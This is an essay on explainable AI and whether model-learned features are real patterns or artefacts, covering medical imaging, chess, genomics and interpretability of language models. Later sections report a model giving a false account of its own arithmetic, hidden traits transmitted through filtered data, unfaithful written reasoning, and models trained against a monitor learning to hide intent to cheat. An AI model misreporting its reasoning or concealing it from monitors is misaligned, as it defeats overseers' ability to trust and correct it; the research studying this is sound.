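People who call a pattern strange rely on a sense of which patterns are natural, and philosophers have found that sense hard to justify. Nelson Goodman invented the colour "grue" to show why. Something is grue if it is green before some future time t, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is green and also grue, because t has not arrived. The evidence fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, yet everyone expects emeralds to be green after t, not blue.

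The mention of a time in grue's definition is not a good reason to reject it, because people who had grown up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (blue before t, green after) would define green as "grue before t, bleen after" and think our word was the odd one. Goodman concluded that we prefer green only because it is entrenched in our practices, perhaps by historical accident.

Training a classifier raises the same problem. In the data used to build the early COVID-19 models, "diseased lungs" and "scans from a particular collection" fit the labels equally well. The two features predict different labels only at a new hospital.

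W. V. Quine replied to Goodman that our preferences come from evolution, which shaped our perception to pick out similarities that were useful for survival and reproduction and to ignore others. We therefore have some reason to trust features that strike us as natural.

This gives us no reason to reject the rest. Our ancestors' survival never depended on reading X-rays or predicting how proteins fold, so we did not evolve to notice the useful patterns in those fields. Quine also expected maturing sciences to gradually discard our inborn sense of similarity and keep whichever features made for successful theories. A feature can also look natural and be unsound. The hospital marker is easy to see, but a model that uses it will fail elsewhere.

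Whether a real pattern is visible can depend on the observer, as it does with bird plumage. Most people have three kinds of colour-detecting cell in the retina, while many animals have four. A patch of feathers that looks uniformly dull to us can show strong contrasts to a bird with four, and those contrasts may explain why a mating display works. A biologist who relied only on human vision would wrongly call the patch irrelevant to the display.

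The example also makes artefacts harder to define. How a colour looks depends on the observer's cells as well as on the feathers, and this dependence nearly fits Buckner's definition of an artefact. The contrast still counts as real, because the feathers reflect light differently and an instrument could measure the difference.

People may still never feel they understand a theory that uses features they cannot perceive. Buckner replies that other merits, such as accuracy, precision and a good fit with the rest of science, may compensate for an explanation being hard to grasp.

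### Buckner's three divisions

Buckner proposes sorting the features a network learns in three steps. Researchers first set aside features that do not predict reliably. They then separate the reliable features that people can recognize from those that people cannot. Finally, they divide the unrecognizable features into artefacts and real patterns that only non-human processing can detect, and distrust the artefacts until someone has explained their origin.

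The Gibbs overshoot in a recording of a heartbeat is a hard case for this scheme. It predicts where the signal changes sharply, so it passes the test of reliability. But because people can see it on a plot, the scheme classes it as a recognizable feature and doesn't include a check for whether it is an artefact. Lens flare raises the same problem. An auditor therefore has to ask about the origin of visible features too.

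Buckner accepts that whether a pattern counts as an undesirable artefact can depend on its use, so knowing its origin is not enough to decide. A doctor who wants to know the heart rate may welcome the overshoot because it makes the sharp changes stand out, but one who uses the same recording to set the voltage of a pacemaker could make a serious mistake.

Buckner leaves the test of reliability to standard methods such as cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. But a model can pass such tests by using a shortcut, as the pneumonia models trained on pooled hospital data did. The boundary between recognizable and unrecognizable features can also move, because people sometimes learn to recognize features they had missed.

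### Blood vessels in the eye

Ophthalmologists don't see whether a patient is a man or a woman when they examine a photograph of the retina. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported a network that could tell, with an AUC of 0.97. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that nobody had yet replicated this result.

Later networks came fairly close. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes one trained on 84,743 photographs from the UK Biobank, a large health study. It scored 0.93 on photographs from the same source, but its accuracy fell from 86.5% on those to 78.6% on photographs from an eye hospital. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used 135,667 photographs from a varied group of patients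 and reached 0.80. Men and women usually attend the same clinics, so signs of which clinic took a photograph are unlikely to explain these results.

Doctors can't learn what to look for from any of these scores. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue that people can learn from models by combining explanations with causal reasoning. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, had already tried a simpler version, using explanations only as a source of ideas. They trained a network to classify photographs of healthy eyes as male or female, and it reached an AUC of 0.73 on new photographs from Vancouver. They then made heat maps. They also altered photographs to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and the optic disc,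 where the nerve leaves the eye, became more distinct.

Delavari and colleagues turned these impressions into 14 measurable hypotheses, such as that men's retinal vessels have more branches. They tested all 14 on 100 photographs that the network had never seen, then retested nine on another 400, and five held up. The table gives the difference in standard deviations between men and women for seven of the nine.

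| Feature | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Held up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of nodes in the vessel network | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Area of vessels in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Size of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
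| Size of the vessel-free zone at the centre | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |

Every difference shrank in the second sample. Picking the hypotheses that look best in a small sample favours those whose results were inflated by chance. Without the second sample, Delavari and colleagues would have reported several false discoveries and exaggerated the true ones.

They then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each person saw pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and had to pick the man's. Before training, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of training, the figures were 65.9% and 66.2%. Accuracy at choosing from such pairs is comparable with an AUC, so people were now not far behind the network's 0.73, although they saw different photographs.

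Years of experience gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with sexing day-old chicks, a job said to need long practice. Beginners matched professionals at it after someone described the right feature to them. Some features may therefore seem invisible only because nobody has pointed them out.

Everyone in the training received both the lesson and 50 practice pairs with the correct answers. People may have picked up other cues from the practice, so we can't tell from the improvement how much the five features helped. Delavari and colleagues also did not test whether the network itself relied on these features. This mattered less for their purpose than it would in an audit, because an unfaithful explanation can still lead to a true hypothesis. The measurements on new photographs support the five differences regardless of how the network works.

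### Knee pain that the standard grade missed

In the next case, the evidence that people had overlooked something is stronger than the explanation of what it was. Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade, and earlier research had suggested causes outside the knee, such as stress. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses an algorithm whose results cast doubt on this view. Its developers trained a network to predict patients' own reports of pain instead of doctors' grades, so it could use anything in the X-ray connected with pain.

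Among 1,295 new patients with X-rays, Black patients had on average 10.6 points more pain than the others, where the standard deviation was 16.2. Adjusting for the usual grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1. This suggests that a good part of the extra pain comes from something in the knee that the grade leaves out. Researchers had developed the grade decades earlier in white British populations.

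Like the predictions of who avoids beer, this result could have come from a shortcut. The developers found no sign that the network depended on flaws in the images or on one recruitment site. It predicted pain within racial groups, so it was not merely recognizing race. When they retrained it without any Black patients, it explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with 4.9 times when equally large training sets included Black patients.

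The doctors' grade was probably missing something, but the developers could not say which features of the knee the network uses, so nobody can yet teach radiologists what to look for. The network's predictions accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the developers had not tested the network on an independent population. If surgeons used its measure in place of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for a replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. We don't know whether those patients would benefit.

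### AlphaZero's ideas and the grandmasters

Chess avoids most of these difficulties. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, so its data could not contain artefacts from hospitals or scanners, and the rules determine who has won. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and human experts do not.

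AlphaZero explores many continuations from a position and prefers one. Schut and colleagues took the network's activations at each step of the preferred continuation and of some rejected ones. They searched for a vector, with as few non-zero entries as possible, whose product with the activations was higher along the preferred continuation than along the rejected ones. Such a vector may represent an aim of AlphaZero's plan. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the comparison.

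Many of these vectors represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student and kept an idea only if the student rarely agreed with the final version on it but could learn it from examples. The student improved more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Requiring that the student not already know the idea removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues then discarded 27.1% of the ideas that passed the teaching test, because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not reconstruct them consistently better than patterns from human games.

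They then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new positions based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
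| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One position shows why the ideas were hard to find. A grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour lures the pawn forward, which exposes Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. If the pawn had not advanced, White would be lost. Strong players know every element of this plan, but their combination surprised the grandmaster. It goes against the usual principles of valuing pieces and developing them quickly.

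Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. The student network had studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, but no grandmasters did, so some of the grandmasters' improvement may come from learning to expect odd moves in general. The researchers think this is less likely with players who routinely search for hidden ideas. They also did not measure whether the grandmasters won more games, only whether they agreed with AlphaZero more often.

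*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a related pattern in another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. This fits the view that strong play depends partly on unfamiliar ideas, although the deeper layers might also store familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

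### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Nobody yet knows whether a recently discovered feature in a blood test for Alzheimer's disease is sound. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA, many of them from dying cells. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, a pattern of small chemical tags on the DNA. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) examines a classifier that the company Prima Mente built on Pleiades, its model of human DNA. Goodfire, which develops methods for explaining models, expected the classifier to rely mainly on methylation.

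Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into components, only a few of which are active at a time. Nine components accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely followed the length of the DNA fragments.

To test this directly, Goodfire measured fragment length in seven ways across 354 regions of the genome. From these 2,478 candidate features, it kept the 11 that were most consistent when it resampled the training data, which came from 81 people. It built similar models from methylation and from estimates of which cells the DNA came from, then tested all the models on 25 people from a separate study.

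| Features in the simple model | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably predicts something in this group, since its interval lies above 0.5. But the intervals overlap too much to show, with only 25 people, whether it really works better than methylation. Resampling also gives limited protection against coincidences, because a chance pattern among the original 81 people will reappear in many resamples.

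Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length might predict the disease because of a confounder. Age and sex are unlikely confounders because the patients and healthy people in the training data were similar in both. Differences in how clinics collected or processed the blood are harder to rule out. Goodfire ranked the measurements within each person, which cancels any effect that lengthens all of that person's fragments equally, but not one that affects some regions more than others.

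The final classifier did no better than chance on a Parkinson's dataset, with an AUC of 0.51. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the pattern may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that relied on a confounder found only in the Alzheimer's samples would probably have failed on that dataset too.

Goodfire says validation in larger groups is under way. More people would narrow the intervals, but the same confounder could remain if clinics again handled the patients' blood differently. Ruling it out would require samples that one laboratory collected and processed the same way for everyone. An experiment showing how Alzheimer's changes the way DNA breaks up would help more, because it would give doctors a reason to expect the pattern in new patients.

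## Unfamiliar mechanisms in language models

Hospital markers and DNA fragment lengths are properties of a model's input. An explanation can also describe the steps a network takes between input and output, and these steps can look strange even when every part of the input is relevant. Language models can explain themselves in fluent English, but these explanations may not match what researchers find in the models' activations.

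### Addition on a clock face

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The training data contained 30% of the possible pairs. The network first memorized these, and it answered nearly all the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

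Nanda and colleagues worked out from the network's weights and activations that it treats each number as a rotation. This works like a dial with 113 positions, on which counting up by one moves the hand 14 positions. Counting from zero to 100 moves the hand 1,400 positions, which is twelve full turns plus 44. Adding 50 moves it another 700, which is six full turns plus 22, so it stops at position 66. Counting from zero to 37 also brings it there, because 37 × 14 = 518, or four full turns plus 66. The answer is therefore 37, which is 150 − 113.

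The network works with the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

Here α is 44 positions, or 140.2 degrees, and β is 22 positions, or 70.1 degrees. The result is (−0.77 × 0.34) − (0.64 × 0.94) = −0.86, the cosine of 210.3 degrees, which is position 66.

With only one dial, the network could confuse the correct answer, 37, with 45, because 45 puts the hand at position 65, right next to the correct position. The network uses five dials, on which counting up by one moves the hand 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions respectively. A candidate answer's score is the cosine of the angle between its position and the hand, summed over the dials. If all five dials count equally, 37 gets the maximum score of 5 and 45 gets 1.4.

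Nanda and colleagues tested this account by erasing parts of the network's output. The network became clearly worse when they erased the part belonging to any one of the five dials, but its error fell by 70% when they erased everything except those five parts.

Schools don't teach this way of adding, but the algebra proves that it works for every pair of numbers. Anyone who knows trigonometry can check the method on paper, whereas researchers need new patients to test whether the strange feature in the Alzheimer's blood test is sound. The proof covers only networks that use this method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that researchers named the method "Clock" and that different training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same task.

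Full language models use similar methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, and proposed that the models add using a version of the Clock method. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It represents each number by its position on several circles, which give the remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and so on.

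When Goodfire changed the sum on these circles, the model named a different month. But Goodfire had to strengthen the circles to many times their natural size, so the experiment does not show how much the model's ordinary answers depend on them. If the account is right, the remainder after dividing by 5 helps the model name a month, though most people would call it irrelevant to the calendar.

### A correct sum with a false explanation

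In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the network and used it to graph which components influenced which others on a given prompt.

For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other looked up the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a final digit of 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

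Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this conversation showed the same components as before. The model's explanation was therefore false, though it was plausible and the faithful one is odd.

The model's explanation correctly proves that the answer is 95, but it doesn't accurately describe how the model got there. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through whatever adjustments improved its predictions.

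The evidence for the lookup of last digits is strong. The component for "6 + 9" is also active in many other texts, including a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year, the model has to add 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this component with the one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The evidence that the model did not carry the 1 is weaker, because a graph can miss steps. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then capture only a small part of the mechanism. The model's account is also partly right, since both methods add 6 and 9.

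Unlike the clock-face method, there is no proof that the two paths always work. If the rough estimate were off by more than five, the nearest number with the correct last digit would be the wrong answer. The model's own account doesn't reveal this weakness because it describes carrying the 1, which works for numbers of any size.

### Removing what people judge irrelevant

Some strange components are faults. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training data was male and every nurse was female, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

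The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, as Goodfire did on the blood test, to split these activations into components. They estimated how much setting each component to zero would change the output, and kept the 67 with the largest effects. They read the passages that activated each one most strongly and decided whether it was related to the person's profession. They judged 55 irrelevant, most obviously those that responded to language about women, and switched them off.

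In the table, an output matches gender if it is "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50% in that column.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Correct profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removal | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
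| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Retraining on the same male professors and female nurses did not bring the bias back. Removing 55 components at random had almost no effect. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, removing the selected components raised accuracy only from 67.7% to 76.0%, but retraining then raised it to 95.0%.

Most repairs for image classifiers need some examples that break the shortcut, such as pictures of blond men. This method needs none, so it is attractive when the shortcut predicts every training label. It relies instead on the people doing the marking to understand what each component responds to and to know what is relevant to the task.

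*Sparse Feature Circuits* could use balanced test data to confirm that its authors had marked the components well. The developers who most need the method have no such data, so they cannot tell a good removal from a bad one. Gender is an easy case because nearly everyone agrees that it should not affect whether a model classifies a biography as a nurse's. But someone applying the same procedure to Llama's calendar sums might switch off the circle for remainders after division by 5 because it looks irrelevant.

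Marks and colleagues say explicitly that unintended signals are a problem because people did not intend the model to use them, even if the signals predict well. Their method therefore makes a model conform to what people intend, whether or not people are right about the task.

Markers may also disagree with one another. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders rated how plausible the descriptions of 40 components were, and agreed on 92.5% of the pass-or-fail decisions. They did not judge whether the components were relevant to a task, so two doctors could agree on what a component responds to and still disagree about whether it matters.

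*SAEBench* (2025) uses an automatic search, instead of a person, to find components related to a chosen concept, such as gender. This takes less labor and is more consistent, but someone has to name the unwanted concept first, whereas a person reading through the components can notice a shortcut that nobody had suspected.

The biographies may be too easy a test. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that a classifier built on a different model reached 92.7% on balanced data after its developers deleted gender-related words from the biased training set. The experiment therefore shows that people can remove a cue carried by particular words, but it is weak evidence that they could remove one that is spread across a whole text or has no name.

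### Traits hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case, which they called subliminal learning, where reading the training data would not help explain the model's behaviour. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) summarizes the procedure. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls, then ask it to continue short sequences of numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. A second model, the student, starts as a copy of the teacher without the instruction and trains on the remaining sequences. Afterwards, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

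To locate the signal, Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across the teacher's replies, which kept the same numbers but destroyed their order. This sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, an OpenAI model. The effect also did not appear between models that had started from different random weights.

A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why a shared starting point would matter. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

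ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. The product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or stays where it is, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. If the student had started from different weights, its J would be different too, and imitating the teacher's numbers could move it in an unrelated direction.

Later work has weakened the claim that a shared base model is necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students and compared them with control students, which had learned from the numbers of a teacher without the trait. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than any control, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those students. When the two differed in both their starting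 weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. In larger models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer through numbers between the unrelated OLMo and Qwen model families. A trait can therefore pass between different models, but transfer through numbers is usually weak or absent.

Tang and colleagues also found that the signal is sometimes simple. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A count of how often each number appears in the Pythia sequences would therefore contain much of the signal, even though a person reading them would see nothing about animals.

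Researchers have also disagreed about whether the effect depends on a particular training method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction that can act in only a few directions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect peaked at an intermediate number of directions and vanished when all the weights were trained. The effect also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same standing instruction as in training and in 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training.

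Feng and colleagues disproved the first of these claims. When they chose a suitable learning rate for each setting, the effect grew stronger as the number of directions fell. On 25,800 sequences from a teacher that favored cats, a student with one direction named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With far more data, training all the weights also passed on the trait. Penalties that keep a model close to its original weights strengthened the effect too, although developers often use them to prevent unwanted changes.

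Models can also pass traits through ordinary text, even to unrelated models, after a filter has removed every mention of the subject. Leakage is part of the explanation, as in the dispute over image perturbations, where Goh tested for faint traces of visible features. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often identify the preference by reading the filtered text. Numbers leave much less room for this kind of leakage.

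*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that the teachers in these experiments love the animal, so the results cannot show whether the student has acquired that preference or has only become more likely to mention the animal.

A faithful explanation of the student's answers would trace them to particular numbers in its training data. People would be right that these numbers have no connection with owls in the wider world. The connection comes from how the teacher's weights link its outputs, which makes the pattern an artefact in Buckner's sense. The pattern can still give a model a trait its developers never chose, and they cannot prevent this by deleting the data that looks relevant.

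### Putting activations into words

Since few people can read activations directly, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in 2026 to describe them in English. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short description. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation, producing ĥ. Training rewards both for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The usual score is

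1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. On three Claude models the method scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this score does not measure whether a description is true. The verbalizer could write "Tuesday" whenever the model was about to rhyme with "rabbit", and "Wednesday" whenever it was about to rhyme with "mouse". The reconstructor could learn this code and recover both activations perfectly, although both descriptions would be false. Anthropic discourages such codes by first training the verbalizer on sensible summaries and then penalizing it for drifting from that style. This keeps the descriptions readable but does not ensure that they are true.

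Editing a description and observing how the model's output changes provides better evidence. In one experiment, Anthropic changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-written couplet and reconstructed activations from both versions. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations made the model end the line with "mouse" about half the time.

Even a successful edit can be interpreted in several ways. Some descriptions suggest that a model believes it is being tested, and experiments confirm that something in its activations distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this could be a response to artificial wording or the test's format rather than a belief. The experiments would give the same results in either case.

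Their argument shows that a high score is not enough, but not how often the descriptions are wrong. Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and checks the findings by other methods. The descriptions have already helped to find at least one fault. They suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, and the researchers traced this to training examples with translated questions but untranslated answers.

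### Reasons in the model's own words

The model explained how it added 36 and 59 only after it had answered, so the explanation could not have influenced the result. Many language models instead write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can influence the answer, because the text becomes part of the model's input, but whether it does has to be tested.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) reviews evidence on whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer into questions and checked whether models that used a hint admitted it. With six kinds of hint, the models disclosed using the hint in well under 20% of cases. Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into written reasoning or paraphrased it to see whether the answer changed. Models varied widely in how much they relied on the text,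 and larger ones seemed to rely on it less.

Šekrst concludes that written reasoning was never really the model's own reasoning, which goes further than the evidence in the review. Tutek and colleagues removed the information in individual steps from a model's weights and found that some steps affected the answer and others did not. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues found that the written reasoning mattered more on problems that required more computation, and in models trained specifically to reason. Omitting a hint from the written reasoning also does not make every other step false.

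If a model writes that it intends to cheat, an auditor has good reason to investigate, but a model that writes only sensible reasons may still have relied on something it left out. Baker and colleagues used a second model to monitor written reasoning for signs of cheating, and found that training too hard against the monitor taught models to hide their intentions and keep cheating. Rewarding a model for reasons that people find acceptable can therefore make its explanations more plausible and less faithful.

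## How people misjudge the features an explanation shows

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a faithful explanation. They may reject a sound feature because it is unfamiliar, or accept a faulty one because it looks sensible. Researchers have tested for both mistakes, usually by showing people models whose strengths or faults the researchers already knew.

### Rejecting words that predict well

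In reviews of car products, the word "fit" predicts a negative review. Customers complain when a part doesn't fit, but they rarely praise one that does, because they expect it to. Similarly, "problems" can predict a positive review because of phrases like "no more problems".

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, give two reasons why a predictive feature can seem strange. The model may have learned an accident of its training data, or the feature may reflect something real that isn't obvious to someone told only that it predicts the label. They studied only the second case. They trained simple classifiers on Amazon reviews and picked influential words that seemed neutral or suggested the opposite of the label they predicted. They kept a word only if removing it made the classifier significantly worse.

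Each of 300 people judged four such words. They said whether the word predicted a positive or a negative review, described situations in which a reviewer would use it that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. People who had no help chose the right sentiment only 50% of the time, no better than chance. They both chose the right sentiment and accepted the word as strong evidence in only 25% of cases, although this was the correct answer for every word.

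Other participants, who saw a pie chart of how often the word appeared in positive and negative reviews, gave more correct answers. But they weren't significantly better at describing situations that would explain the pattern, and they didn't find the system more understandable or trustworthy. They had accepted a sound feature without knowing why it was sound. A similar chart for the hospital marker would show that it goes with disease, so it might persuade people just as easily to accept a shortcut. People did best when they saw both the chart and a list of typical phrases containing the word, such as "5 minutes to install" for "minutes".

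Qu and colleagues chose the words because they were puzzling, so these percentages don't tell us how often people reject sound features in general.

### Accepting a background that should not matter

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested for the opposite mistake. They asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether trespassers near a railway were in danger. They explained each decision by showing five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. The AI is probably using any property that all five share with the original picture and ignoring any property that varies among them.

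People gave the AI higher ratings when the five pictures matched the original in the person's distance from the tracks (60.1 out of 100, against 48.5 when distance varied), the direction they faced (58.4 against 50.2) and what they were doing (57.4 against 51.2). All three matter for safety. The background was irrelevant to safety because all the photographs came from one testing facility and the backgrounds differed only superficially. A constant background should have lowered the ratings, because it suggested that the AI was relying on the scenery. But the average rating was 55.0 with a constant background and 53.6 with a varied one, not a significant difference. Only five people preferred varied backgrounds by at least five points, while 14 preferred constant ones.

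When distance varied, people gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. The pictures would share a background if the AI had learned a shortcut and recognized the place instead of the danger. An instruction video had warned everyone that pictures can be too similar, and that such an AI might fail on other images.

The participants were not railway experts. But an identical background is easier to notice than many real shortcuts, such as a model's reliance on sunny weather.

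### Looking for a signal nobody has mentioned

Auditors often don't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem by planting false signals in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The signals were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, and each appeared only with a particular label. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images produced that label more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

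They tested heat maps and two other kinds of explanation, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a label depends on a concept, such as the tag, that the user defines with example images. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction.

Heat maps and TCAV could reveal the tag or the stripes to someone who already suspected them, but they worked poorly for the blur. Heat maps also wrongly suggested that models relied on features they ignored. Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps for dog photographs with a tag against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Simple gradient maps scored 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that ignored it.

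They then showed 200 people a dog-breed classifier and asked whether they would recommend it, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. A randomly chosen group received a warning about possible false signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
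|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. The study measured willingness to recommend a model, so it does not show how many people noticed the signal. Heat maps may have made some people suspicious, since the faulty model's median rating fell from 4 to 3, but 3 is only the midpoint of the scale. To use TCAV, someone has to think of the tag and collect pictures of it, so it is of little use to an auditor who suspects nothing.

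### Clinicians and biased models

In medicine, a fault that people miss can lead to a wrong diagnosis. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions and viewed chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without AI, they were 73.0% accurate. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from deliberately biased ones, and about half of them also saw heat maps.

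| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps pointed to irrelevant information, such as low bone density. Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw biased predictions, and showing them heat maps as well recovered only 2.3 of those points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps may have helped somewhat, but even the upper end of that interval would leave a loss of about four points.

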